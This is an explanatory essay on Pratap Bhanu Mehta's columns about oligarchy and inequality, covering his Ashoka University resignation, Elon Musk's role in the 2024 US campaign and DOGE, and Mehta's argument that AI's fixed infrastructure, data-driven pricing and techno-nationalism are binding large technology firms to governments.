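# Pratap Bhanu Mehta on AI, technology oligarchs and concentrated private power

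## Who Mehta is and the events he was writing about

Pratap Bhanu Mehta (born 1967) is an Indian scholar of political theory, the history of ideas and Indian constitutional law. He teaches at Princeton University and writes a column for The Indian Express, a national English-language daily. In his columns he argues that very large private fortunes turn into political power that citizens cannot hold to account and, more recently, that artificial intelligence is tying a few big firms and their governments together in a way that favours control rather than democracy. He writes about who controls AI and whom they answer to, not about the technical problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend.

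Mehta studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then took a doctorate in politics at Princeton, writing his dissertation on Adam Smith. He has taught at Harvard and at New York University's law school. He was president of the Centre for Policy Research (CPR), a think tank in New Delhi, and then vice-chancellor, or executive head, of Ashoka University from July 2017 to July 2019. His books include *The Burden of Democracy* (2003). *Professor Pratap Mehta*, a profile from St John's College, Oxford, quotes the citation for his Infosys Prize, in which a jury led by the economist Amartya Sen praised his willingness "to challenge reigning orthodoxies".

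He has also resigned from official posts under governments of both main parties. In 2006 he left the National Knowledge Commission, which advised the prime minister, to protest the Congress-led government's higher-education policy. In 2016, under Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) government, he quit the executive committee of the Nehru Memorial Museum and Library over the choice of a politically connected bureaucrat as its director.

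Sources differ slightly on his current titles. The podcast Ideas of India introduced him in May 2026 as Princeton's Laurance Rockefeller Professor for Distinguished Teaching, while his Oxford college lists that post as a visiting one. He is an honorary senior fellow at CPR, according to Tel Aviv University's *Lectures*. The British Academy's *Professor Pratap Bhanu Mehta FBA* still lists him as CPR's chief executive, which is out of date.

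### The resignation from Ashoka

Mehta has seen first-hand how a private institution behaves under political pressure. Ashoka, a liberal arts university outside Delhi, depends on philanthropy from wealthy founders. He stepped down as its vice-chancellor in 2019, citing a wish to "return to a more full-time academic life" (Newslaundry, *Pratap Bhanu Mehta resigns as professor at Ashoka University*, 2021), but stayed on as a professor. In March 2021 he resigned the professorship too. In his resignation letter, reproduced in full in Scroll.in's *It's been made clear I may be considered a political liability*, he explained that a meeting with the founders had left him in no doubt that Ashoka might regard its link with him as a "political liability", and that his public writing "is perceived to carry risks for the university".

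Mehta did not write in his letter that the founders had dismissed him, or that anyone in government had asked them to, and he left open who perceived the risk. The Indian Express went further, reporting that the founders had told him they could no longer protect him in the "current political environment", according to an Agence France-Presse report in Dawn, a Pakistani daily. The AFP report also relayed the student newspaper's claim that the board had welcomed the resignation because it would help the university acquire land. The university called the students' account untrue, and nothing in Mehta's letter supports it.

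Ashoka's leaders gave their own version within days. The vice-chancellor, Malabika Sarkar, told students that the trustees had not asked Mehta to leave, Scroll.in reported. On 21 March, Sarkar, chancellor Rudrangshu Mukherjee and colleagues conceded "some lapses in institutional processes" in *Joint Statement*, which Mehta also signed, but they did not name the lapses. Mukherjee then wrote separately to students and parents that the founders "have never interfered with academic freedom". As evidence, he said that teachers at Ashoka design their own courses and choose their own methods of teaching and assessment, according to ThePrint's *There have been lapses, says Ashoka University in joint statement*. That may well be true, but these examples all concern the classroom, and Mehta's difficulty had come from what he published in newspapers.

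Colleagues mostly took Mehta's side. Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Modi government, resigned two days after him, and about 90 faculty members declared their solidarity, according to The Wire's *My Association With Ashoka Considered a Political Liability*. Mehta turned down appeals to return. He told students that the circumstances behind his resignation would not change "for the foreseeable future". He asked the faculty what it would take to build liberal universities in a country with illiberal politics.

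Majumdar (2021), another Ashoka professor, concluded in *Is academic freedom still viable in private Indian universities?* that financial autonomy does not remove the fear of government anger. If the press accounts are right, the episode also suggests that rich men cannot always command the state, since Ashoka's founders gave way despite having the money and legal control of the institution.

### The columns

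Mehta wrote about concentrated wealth long before he wrote about AI. In 1962 an American political scientist judged that the principle of equality was having a revolutionary effect in India. Mehta (2012), in *Why We Don’t Talk About Inequality*, found the word "revolutionary" extravagant for a society with such "egregiously obscene forms of inequality". He also objects to domination. In an interview with the journalist Beauchamp, *Liberalism Isn't a Western Concept*, he traced liberalism to a basic human impulse, the hatred of being dominated by others, which in India grew out of the experience of caste oppression. On that view, private people can dominate others just as officials can.

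Two Indian Express columns from early 2026 are central to his argument about private power and AI:

- "Equality is not the enemy of growth – oligarchy is", from January 2026. The date is the 13th in Vision IAS's *Equality is not the enemy of growth* (2026), a digest for civil-service candidates, and the 14th in QOSHE's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta*, an aggregator's list of his columns.
- A column on AI, which QOSHE dates to 21 February 2026. Its headline begins "As we contemplate possibilities of AI" and ends "enduring transformations in state-capital relations". State-capital relations are the terms on which governments and large owners of capital depend on, constrain and help each other.

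Mehta wrote two more columns related to the theme in the same months. One, dated 3 February, treats the Epstein files as evidence about "the nature of collective power". A version of it appeared in the magazine Persuasion as *The Epstein Files and Elite Moral Collapse*. The other, *Revisiting ‘The Wealth of Nations’ and its abiding suspicion of concentrated power* (2026), came out on 9 March, the 250th anniversary of Adam Smith's book, and returned to the subject of Mehta's doctorate.

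QOSHE's list of Mehta's articles includes unsigned newspaper editorials and at least one column credited in its headline to another writer, Yogendra Yadav. It also includes an October 2025 piece, "Take a bow, AI — you're getting closer to humanity", but the headline has no byline, so there is no good reason to treat the piece as his.

### Oligarchy, capture and accountability

Oligarchy is rule by the wealthy few, or a system in which their wealth reliably buys them political power. The usual modern example is Russia in the 1990s, where a few very rich men had power over both the government and the media.

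Aristotle defined oligarchy more narrowly. *Is the United States turning into an oligarchy?* (Putterman, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, cites the political scientist Graeme Robertson, who explained that Aristotle distinguished aristocracy, in which a few rule in the interest of the whole country, from oligarchy, in which they rule for themselves. Applying that definition requires knowing whose interests the rulers mean to serve. Whether money buys power is easier to establish, because donations, appointments and contracts leave records. Robertson added that oligarchy and democracy can exist together, since a country may hold free and fair elections and still let the rich have the decisive say.

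Political capture happens when firms or rich individuals bend laws, regulators or public spending to their own benefit, even though these ought to govern them. For example, a contractor captures the government's purchasing rules if he helps to write them and makes them suit his own company.

Democratic accountability means that citizens can use elections, courts, legislatures and a free press to question, correct and remove those who hold power over them. An American cabinet secretary needs the Senate's consent to take office, must answer to congressional committees, and usually leaves office when voters defeat the president. The owner of a social network faces none of these checks, even if he strongly influences what voters read.

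### From the 2024 campaign to DOGE

That last example describes Elon Musk, who already ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX when he bought the social network Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. He owned one of the main places where Americans argue about politics before he became the largest donor in an American election.

The law had made spending on that scale possible. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on what corporations and unions may spend on elections independently of candidates, and committees that take unlimited donations soon followed. *American Broligarchy* (Norden and Weiner, 2025), published in Time magazine, calls the ruling the most notorious of several that gave the wealthiest donors a more direct part in politics. Norden and Weiner work at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. According to an analysis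 by the center, technology billionaires financed the winning campaign of 2024 in ways that would have been illegal a few elections earlier.

Musk supported Donald Trump through America PAC, a political action committee, which raises and spends money on elections. According to Putterman, it spent more than $200 million on Trump's behalf. That figure comes from an Associated Press report of 11 November 2024 that relied on an unnamed source, so it is better treated as an early estimate than as a final total. Putterman also cites OpenSecrets' count, in which Musk was the biggest of five donors who each spent more than $100 million in the 2024 election cycle, and another 35 each spent between $10 million and $100 million.

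He also campaigned in person. On 5 October 2024 he spoke at Trump's rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, where a gunman had tried to kill Trump in July. A photograph of the two men there accompanies The Jakarta Post's *Connections, power and privilege* (2025). The Star's opinion column *Maga lodestar* (2024) recounts that Trump promised over the same months to bring Musk into government. In his victory speech on 6 November, Trump announced that "a star is born" and spent about four minutes on Musk, according to Narayanan (2024) in *Donald Trump and Elon Musk may not remain BFFs for long*.

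Musk was still a private citizen when he joined calls with foreign leaders after the election. In December, before Trump took office, he helped to defeat a government spending bill. Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had already stopped The Washington Post, which he owns, from endorsing Kamala Harris, and in January Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme. Critics saw these decisions as attempts to win Trump's favour. Putterman reports this view for PolitiFact but does not prove it, and PolitiFact had been part of the programme that Zuckerberg ended.

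On 15 January 2025 President Joe Biden used his farewell address to warn that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America of extreme wealth, power, and influence" and of a "tech-industrial complex". Scholars whom Putterman interviewed would not call the warning simply true or false. Richard Briffault of Columbia Law School heard it as "opinion and prediction", though with a lot of evidence behind it. Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center thought "oligarchy" too broad a word for a yes-or-no verdict. He rejected any comparison with Russia in the 1990s, but called it "an oligarchic situation" when a man with federal contracts helps make procurement decisions.

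Five days after the speech, at Trump's inauguration in the Capitol, Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai sat in front of many of the incoming cabinet. Logos' *The Path to Oligarchic Governance* also lists Tim Cook of Apple, and cites the photographs as "stark evidence" that Americans now live under oligarchic rule. The seating is not enough to prove that, because it shows that the guests had access but not what they got for it. The political theorist Müller suggested that oligarchs who put themselves on display may be more vulnerable politically than those who buy influence quietly.

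U.S. News & World Report, in figures Putterman cites, put the combined wealth of the billionaires joining the Trump administration at more than $382 billion. Without Musk and others who held no cabinet post, the total was about $11.8 billion, still a hundred times the net worth of Biden's cabinet.

On the day of the inauguration Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the cost-cutting body that Musk led in practice. It was not legally a department, which only Congress can create. The order renamed a White House technology unit, the United States Digital Service, set up a temporary organisation within it, and required the head of every federal agency to form a DOGE team. Its stated purpose was to modernise the government's software and make the government more efficient. The order gave DOGE access to agencies' unclassified records and computer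 systems, but no power to close an agency or dismiss its staff. Those decisions formally stayed with the agencies' heads and, for anything set by law, with Congress.

Practice was very different, and by early March Norden and Weiner were describing Musk as a campaign donor "openly running huge parts of the federal government", closing agencies and firing workers with no apparent regard for his own conflicts of interest. In February Musk had stood beside Trump in the Oval Office and attacked the "unelected bureaucracy". Musk was himself unelected, and that irony is the theme of The Free Press Journal's *Unelected Elon Slashes Through The Oldest Democracy*. Also in February, a White House official told a federal court that Musk was a senior adviser to the president with no formal authority to make government decisions.

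This made Musk hard to hold to account. On paper he made no decisions that anyone could challenge, and he had never needed Senate confirmation. Opponents sued anyway, and the Brennan Center noted that he was already meeting legal and political resistance. He was also a special government employee, a status that federal law limits to 130 days' work in a year. He left DOGE at the end of May 2025, a few days before he and Trump fell out in public.

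## How private wealth becomes political power

Mehta set out his general account of how money turns into power in January 2026, in "Equality is not the enemy of growth – oligarchy is", a column about inequality in general and India in particular. The column is not about technology firms, which he took up a month later in *As we contemplate possibilities of AI, it is wreaking enduring transformations* (2026).

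Mehta was writing a month after the World Inequality Report 2026 came out. Bhushan's *Why India More Unequal Than Sub-Saharan Africa* gives the report's figures for India. The top tenth of earners take 58 per cent of national income and the bottom half take 15 per cent. The top one per cent take 22.6 per cent, their highest share since colonial times, and hold about 40 per cent of the country's wealth. On average, a person in the top one per cent has about 75 times the income of a person in the bottom half.

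The Vision IAS digest lists four common objections to equality and Mehta's reply to each. GKToday's *Why Equality Is Not the Enemy of Growth*, an essay for exam candidates dated 14 January, does not name Mehta, but it gives the same four replies in the same order and is very probably a rewrite of his column. Some of the illustrations may be GKToday's own.

### Four objections to equality

Mehta answers the first objection, that poverty matters and inequality is a distraction from it, by arguing that inequality affects how much growth helps the poor. Economists measure this with the growth elasticity of poverty, the percentage by which the poverty rate falls when average income rises by one per cent. If 20 per cent of the population is poor and average income grows by 5 per cent, the poverty rate falls to 18 per cent with an elasticity of two, but only to 19 per cent with an elasticity of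 one. Mehta holds that high inequality lowers the elasticity. He adds that unequal societies spend too little on health, education and social protection, which people need to leave poverty for good.

GKToday cites India, where decades of growth have coincided with malnutrition, poor learning in schools and stagnant real wages for many workers. This is good evidence that growth was not enough, but weaker evidence that inequality was the reason, since badly run schools and clinics could have produced much the same result in a more equal country.

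Mehta answers the objection that equality hurts enterprise by arguing that concentrated wealth hurts it too, because established firms can use their money to get laws and regulators that favour them over newcomers. Inequality also narrows the group of people who can afford to start a business. Someone who has mortgaged the family's only field cannot fail and try again the way someone whose parents own property in Delhi can. Inequality also draws talented people towards rents (income from a protected position such as a licence or a monopoly) instead of making anything new. GKToday concedes that some inequality may encourage effort, so the argument is only against extreme inequality.

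The third objection, that equality needs a controlling state, is especially strong in India, where governments spent decades deciding which firms could produce what. Mehta replies that high inequality often requires more discretionary power, which lets officials decide case by case. GKToday's examples are subsidies to capital, selective tax enforcement, lenient regulation of large firms and improvised bailouts. Every such decision is worth money to somebody, so the rich have a reason to cultivate the officials who make it.

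This is why Mehta favours universal public services. If every child has a place at a decent school, no official chooses which children deserve one, and no parent has to ask a politician for help getting one. Officials and politicians then have fewer favours to sell. The argument is good but incomplete, because universal services still leave officials a good deal of discretion, such as over who gets the contract to build a hospital. They also would not stop a rich man from buying a television channel or paying for a party's election campaign.

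The last objection is that equality is a politics of resentment, which would drag down the successful to make others feel better. Mehta thinks people exaggerate the political force of resentment. He wants to keep inequality from damaging society, for example by eroding social trust. People who do not trust one another ask for more rules, so inequality can lead to the over-regulation that businesses complain about.

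### Wealth and power over others

Mehta answers the charge of resentment by arguing that people object to wealth mainly when it turns into power over them and takes away their dignity and their say as citizens. His whole argument depends on this distinction between wealth itself and wealth that becomes power. A steel magnate who buys a yacht has only spent his money. If he pays for the campaign of the minister who sets steel tariffs, he gains some control over what other people pay for steel, and they cannot vote him out.

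Mehta allows that a society can accept unequal wealth as long as the inequality does not make democratic citizenship meaningless. By that test, two countries with the same distribution of wealth could deserve different verdicts if one had independent regulators and strict limits on political donations and the other had neither.

But if the harm lies in the conversion of wealth into power, a government might block the conversion directly, with campaign-finance and competition law, and leave the fortunes alone. To defend equality as well, Mehta must also argue that the very rich will sooner or later capture those laws too. His remarks on political capture suggest that they will. Whether the laws can resist capture is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from country to country.

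The conversion of wealth into political power is also hard to prove. ThePrint quotes Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, on the abrupt end of his tenure. Rajan said that business interests have political connections that work for them "silently or explicitly". He did not say that businessmen had removed him, but he said he did not want to dissociate his departure from those interests entirely.

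The same article cites the political theorist Brian Barry's question of whether capitalists in a competitive democracy have power or are merely lucky. Power here means the ability to bring about a desired outcome by acting. If a finance minister cuts corporate tax because she believes it will win her the next election, industrialists get what they wanted without having done anything to get it. Barry's question is awkward for Mehta because a run of policies friendly to the rich does not prove that the rich are ruling. To show that they are, he needs cases in which money changed the decision.

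### Adam Smith on the owners of capital

Mehta sees Adam Smith as a forerunner of this argument. In his anniversary column, Mehta writes that Smith "sought to rescue capitalism from capitalists". Smith's target was mercantilism, the system of import duties, export subsidies and chartered monopolies through which eighteenth-century European states tried to enrich themselves. Mehta calls Smith's critique "a diagnosis of how states are captured by vested interests". In Smith's account, merchants combine and persuade the legislature that protecting them serves the nation. Consumers then pay more, and the country becomes poorer.

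Adam Smith supported free trade partly because foreign competition limits the power of private firms that would otherwise dominate the home market. Suspicion of big capital therefore need not lead to state control.

Mehta also reinterprets Smith's remark that we do not owe our dinner to the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker, taking it to be about independence. A customer who can pay does not have to beg, and buyer and seller can "address one another as equals". Mehta adds that this is hard to imagine without "a wide and relatively egalitarian diffusion of wealth". That last step is his own inference, but a reasonable one, because a hungry man with no money and only one baker nearby cannot bargain as an equal. The passage also helps to explain why Mehta likes universal services, which people can use without asking for a favour. Smith wanted public education to counter the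 way repetitive work stunts the mind.

Boucoyannis (2014), writing for the London School of Economics, partly supports this reading. She argues that Smith's system would have prevented steep inequality, and that he attacked the rich and powerful for distorting the economy through rentier practices. On her account, however, this limit on inequality resulted from a system designed to maximise the wealth of nations rather than from a moral concern with equality. Mehta, by contrast, treats a fairly even spread of wealth as a condition of the independence that markets promise.

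A passage in Smith that Mehta does not cite in the column would have served him even better. Engelsberg Ideas' *Adam Smith* notes that the additions Smith published in 1784 begin with the words "Wealth, as Mr Hobbes says, is power". Smith immediately qualified this, writing that a great fortune may give its owner the means of acquiring civil or military power, but that merely possessing it does not convey either. The power it gives directly is the power to purchase. Mehta drew a very similar distinction in January.

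Mehta ends by praising Smith's suspicion of concentrated power "wherever it may exist", which covers governments as well as merchants.

### The Epstein files and collective power

In February 2026, after the release of records on Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019, Mehta wrote about a kind of influence less visible than donations and tariffs. In the Persuasion version, he distinguishes between people who committed crimes, people who behaved reprehensibly within the law, and people who did neither but condoned what was going on. Courts can deal only with the first group. Mehta is more interested in what all three groups could do together, as an elite that abused its sexual, financial, legal, political and intellectual power "without shame and with impunity".

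Mehta uses Epstein's private island to explain how a wealthy elite escapes judgment. He argues that people treat the island as an exception, an offshore place where the normal rules lapsed, so they need not ask what the scandal implies about the centre. He compares this to offshore finance, which looks peripheral but in his view magnifies the crimes of the financial centre. Mehta says the Roman historians Tacitus, Sallust and Livy saw the vices of the powerful as a sign, and sometimes a cause, of political decline, whereas modern people separate public from private life and treat corruption as "a matter of institutional containment". He wonders whether the Romans were "onto something", though he does not quite side with them.

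The essay adds an idea missing from the January column, that influence can pass through acquaintance and shared secrets as well as payments. Mehta finds it remarkable that so many governments felt they had to go through one middleman.

The files are limited evidence about a whole ruling class, though. They pick out people who had dealings with Epstein, and being named in them does not establish wrongdoing. The essay is also somewhat at odds with Mehta's other writing. In January he described a rich class that bends the state to protect its interests, but here he sees "no grand purposes, not even a political economy", only hucksters and fragile egos. Perhaps both kinds of people exist, but reforms that would stop the first, such as tighter rules on lobbying, might do little about the second. There was also a small measure of democratic accountability in the files' release, since legislation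 introduced by a Republican, Thomas Massie, and a Democrat, Ro Khanna, forced some disclosure on the powerful after years of delay.

### Trump's America

By February 2025, people across the political spectrum were using the word "oligarchy" to describe the new US administration, according to Michigan Public's *What Americans can learn from the story of Russia's oligarchs* (2025). Mehta took up a wider subject that March in *Under Trump, America teeters on the edge of authoritarianism* (2025), which warned that the country was at risk of "authoritarian nihilism".

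Mehta grants that the government came to power with as real a popular mandate as modern democracies provide. He argues that it then uses "small kernels of truth" in its criticism of the old order to justify a total revolution, and uses democracy's own structures to subvert its spirit. The rest of his argument comes from Vision IAS's summary, *Under Trump, America teeters on the edge of authoritarianism* (2025). In that account, the president governs by decree and values personal loyalty over professional competence, while his supporters present the checks on him as an elite plot against the people. Law enforcement becomes unpredictable enough to frighten people who have done nothing wrong, for whom the legal process is itself a punishment. Independent institutions mostly adapt rather than resist. Mehta calls this nihilism because he sees no constructive goal behind it, only personal power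 and destruction.

Mehta argues that the administration denounces oligarchy while serving it, exposes old corruption to excuse new conflicts of interest, and blurs the line between the public and private sectors.

If voters are angry, with some justice, about lobbyists and well-connected officials, a leader can gain trust by attacking those people and then put his own rich allies in their place. Anyone who complains about the new conflicts of interest then seems to be defending the old ones. The January column describes a different route, in which the rich capture a state that is otherwise trying to govern. In Mehta's America, an elected leader takes most of the initiative and the rich benefit, which makes it harder to tell who is using whom.

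These lines fit Musk, who held federal contracts and was running DOGE when the column appeared. But neither Vision IAS's summary nor the surviving opening sentences mention him. QOSHE's list of Mehta's columns, which runs from June 2025 to April 2026, contains no headline about Musk, though it starts too late to cover the 2024 campaign or most of his time in government. Mehta's argument applies well to Musk, but there is no good reason to attribute a particular view of Musk to Mehta.

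### The objection from growth

Many economists in India would reply that this is the wrong thing to worry about. Swaminathan Aiyar, an economics columnist, argues this in *Oxfam is wrong. Inequality plus growth is better*, on his site Swaminomics. The charity Oxfam had reported that inequality in India fell between 1950 and 1980 and widened later, especially after the market reforms of 1991. Aiyar says it is plainly false to suggest that the poor were better off in the earlier period.

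Mehta recalls what the pursuit of equality involved under Indira Gandhi. The top rate of income tax reached 97.75 per cent, there was also a wealth tax of 3.5 per cent, and the government nationalised banks, general insurance and coal. At those rates, someone who earned 10 rupees on 100 rupees of capital would have kept about 22 paise after income tax and owed 3.50 rupees in wealth tax.

Growth can favour Aiyar's side of the argument, because poorer people can become better off even as their share of income falls. In an invented example, an economy grows at 3.5 per cent a year for thirty years with its distribution unchanged, and the income of the poorer half multiplies by 2.8. If the economy instead grows at 6 per cent a year over the same period and the poorer half's share falls by a quarter, that half's income multiplies by 4.3.

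Others have made milder versions of the same case:

- Project Syndicate's *The Billionaire Raj?* accepts the figures on rising inequality but calls them incomplete, and suggests that more inequality may be a small price for less poverty.
- The Government of India's *Inequality and Growth* (2021), a chapter of its annual Economic Survey, treats unequal opportunity as usually far more objectionable than unequal outcomes.
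- The Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström recommends education, wider ownership of assets and redistribution led by growth, in Business Standard's *India needs to lift the poor, not take down the rich* (2026).

This objection is a serious challenge to Mehta's first reply, about poverty. He needs evidence that a less unequal India would have grown about as fast, and the country's record in the thirty years before 1980 is not encouraging. Aiyar's history also counts against Mehta's reply about state control, because India's main attempt at equality came with a very intrusive state. Mehta can answer that he is recommending schools and clinics, not nationalised coal. He and Waldenström hardly disagree about education.

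But the objection is about income and does not answer Mehta's point about power. A country can halve its poverty rate while a few families take over its newspapers and win the loyalty of its ministers. To answer him, a defender of growth would have to argue that growth itself keeps the rich in check, perhaps because new firms keep overtaking old ones. That may happen in some industries, but Mehta worries that the old firms will use their influence to prevent it.

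IMPRI's *Inequality, not just about Taxing the Rich* puts growth first but seems to recognize the difficulty. Although it flatly rejects the economist Thomas Piketty's advice that India should tax the wealth of the super-rich, it accepts that inequality damages people's sense that the system is just. It then imagines a lawsuit between Daridra Narayan, who lives in a slum, and "Mukesh Adani", named after Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani, two of India's richest men. The law is supposed to treat the two as equals, but even if growth doubled Daridra Narayan's income, he would still face the other man's lawyers.

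## How AI binds large firms to the state

In January 2026 Mehta described rich people using the state for their own ends. In his column of 21 February, his fullest statement on AI, he argues that AI is changing what large firms and governments need from each other. That month India hosted an international AI summit with delegations from over 80 countries and about 300,000 participants, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026). Mehta began with a less hopeful subject, the backlash against globalisation.

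### Two explanations of the backlash

Mehta sets out two theories of why so many voters and governments turned against open trade. In the familiar one, globalisation made countries richer overall, but governments did not compensate the people whose factory jobs disappeared or whose wages stagnated, and many also feared cultural displacement. If that is right, the remedy is to rebuild welfare states and cushion the shocks, and the basic terms between governments and capital need not change.

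The other theory is that technological change, "culminating in artificial intelligence", has altered the interests of the winners, the large firms, so the open world economy suits them less well than it did. On this theory, inequality and resentment, which Mehta notes have long been features of capitalism, are not the main reason the old order collapsed. He calls the theory "more conspiratorial" and thinks it probably competes with the first rather than adding to it.

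The dates are a problem for this second theory, because Britain voted to leave the European Union and America elected Trump in 2016, six years before ChatGPT and the data-centre boom that followed. Mehta could answer that AI is only the culmination of the change he describes, but he does not say which earlier technology had already turned firms against open markets. The theories also seem more compatible than he allows. A laid-off steelworker may vote for tariffs because nobody helped him, while a chip company lobbies for subsidies because it needs a new factory.

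Much of the column depends on the idea of exit, a firm's power to put pressure on governments and workers because it can move its investment to another country. In the manufacturing era, firms split production across countries to take advantage of wage differences. A credible threat to leave was often enough to hold down wages or taxes.

Mehta connects this to Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi argued that in most societies economic life had been embedded in social relations, so custom, religion and politics limited what people could buy and sell. In his account, the market society of the nineteenth century reversed this and made social life serve the market. Mehta argues that globalisation left states "increasingly embedded in markets", since a finance minister planning a tax had to think first about where investors might go. He now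 sees "a re-embedding of capital in the state", in which firms answer to the state but not necessarily to its citizens. Many people had hoped that the backlash against globalisation would instead put markets back under society's control.

### Assets that cannot leave

Mehta's first reason is that the most advanced AI needs a lot of expensive equipment in fixed places. He compares today's leading technology firms with the infrastructure monopolies of the early twentieth century. He writes that data centres, chip factories and power grids are not "footloose assets" and that they tie their owners to particular jurisdictions.

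A hypothetical clothing manufacturer employs 2,000 workers at $150 a month, so its wage bill is $3.6 million a year. The government then raises the minimum wage by 30 per cent, which adds about $1.1 million a year. If shipping the sewing machines to a cheaper neighbouring country and training new staff would cost $1.5 million, the firm would recover that in under a year and a half, so the government has good reason to take a threat to leave seriously.

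Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an entry in the research group's directory of such sites, puts its capital cost at $35.8 billion and its computing equipment's power capacity at 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Spread over six years, roughly the working life of a server, the capital cost comes to about $6 billion a year, whether the site runs or not. If Tennessee imposed a new tax of $500 million a year, and moving meant a year's closure, the owner would lose as much by moving as it would pay in twelve years of the tax, by which time the chips would be long obsolete. It would also need a new building.

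The chips and other computing equipment could be moved by lorry. Google told investors that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of its recent spending on technical infrastructure. The power supply is harder to replace, because few places have nearly a gigawatt of spare electricity.

Mehta is right about Colossus 2 now that it exists. But SpaceXAI could have built it somewhere else, and before construction starts a firm can make governments compete for the project. Economists who study foreign investment call this the obsolescing bargain. The investor has more bargaining power until it spends the money, and then the host does. Even in Memphis, the company took advantage of a border by putting gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests this may have been to get them approved faster.

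In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had more than $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year total between $720 billion and $740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, figures that Chittum (2026) also reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but they support Mehta's claim that the business is extraordinarily capital-intensive.

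They also limit what he can conclude from it. Fitzgerald puts the four firms' lifetime capital spending at just over $2 trillion and thinks they will probably spend another $1 trillion in 2027. The firms can put that new money wherever the terms are best. Governments know this, and India's budget for 2026–27 gives foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they use Indian data centres for global cloud services, as the Indian minister Hardeep Singh Puri (2026) explained in *From Panini to the AI stack*. Two decades of tax relief suggest that capital still has bargaining power.

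### Data centres abroad

American firms also build data centres in other countries, which further complicates the claim about territory. A company with sites in Virginia, Ireland and Mumbai can send its next computing job to whichever site it prefers, without moving any buildings. This is a mild form of exit that clothing manufacturers with several factories have also long used.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Building computing capacity abroad does not free an American firm from Washington's control. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a US rule of January 2025 would have required the big American cloud companies to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside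 that group. The rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew, was an attempt to govern machines on foreign soil because of who owned them.

This weakens Mehta's point about territory but supports his larger argument. A data centre in Mumbai may still depend on decisions made in Washington about chips and ownership. The firm remains tied to a state, but the state with more power over it may not be the one where the data centre is located.

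### Which firms lead

Mehta names Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google as the firms leading the transformation. Apple fits this list least well. It is not among Fitzgerald's four big spenders, which include Meta, or among the five firms that, by Epoch AI's estimate, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Apple is closer to Mehta's picture of the manufacturing era, since it designs its phones in California and relies on suppliers in Asia to assemble them.

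The list also leaves out Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). And it omits the companies best known for AI itself, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These two are the main users of two of the three largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's ranking, and the third, Colossus 2, also serves Anthropic.

A better list would strengthen the case for concentration, because the five large owners' share was only 63 per cent at the start of 2024. But it would weaken the description of these firms as "vertically integrated". Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's computers. Meta is paying for only a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which Fitzgerald expects to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings when they are finished. A tenant can leave when a lease ends, although the owner cannot move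 the building.

### Prices, data and surveillance

Mehta's second reason concerns information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, which no planner could collect. If frost ruins the coffee harvest, the price rises and people drink less coffee, even if they never hear about the frost. Mehta thinks AI reverses this, so that "information becomes price". A seller who knows that a customer's refrigerator broke yesterday can charge her more for a new one than he charges her neighbour. Markets then become less a way of discovering what things are worth and more a system of "computational allocation", run by whoever holds the data.

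A legislature can forbid personalized pricing or restrict what data firms collect, so a company that relies on either wants favorable rules. Governments would like to know more about their citizens. Mehta sees a possible bargain in which "capital extracts data; the state gains surveillance capacity", and the same infrastructure is used to serve customers and watch citizens.

The first half of this is sound, since no firm can use personal data on a large scale for long if the law forbids it. The second half has less support, because Mehta gives no example of a company handing over data or of a government rewarding one for doing so. He introduces the bargain as a possibility, but two sentences later he states as fact that "capital helps the state control its citizens". The need for permission can also work in the public's favour, because a legislature can refuse it.

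This reason is also hard to combine with the one about fixed assets, because the AI that threatens privacy may not be the kind that ties firms to a location. A shop can set a different price for each customer with fairly modest software, and a police force can search phone records without a gigawatt of electricity.

### Rivalry over technology

His third reason is that states now compete less for access to one another's markets and more for control of technology, including chips, rare earth minerals, cloud services and large general-purpose models. Under a policy of techno-nationalism, the state and large domestic firms pursue such control together as a national aim. Mehta finds this alignment clearest in China, where the ruling party has long fused political authority with strategic industries. He sees the United States moving the same way through export controls, subsidies for chip makers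 and national security reviews.

This is the best supported of his three reasons, and computing capacity in China and the United States is good evidence for it. China has the buildings and electricity, with over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds against 56 in the United States, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. But Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China.

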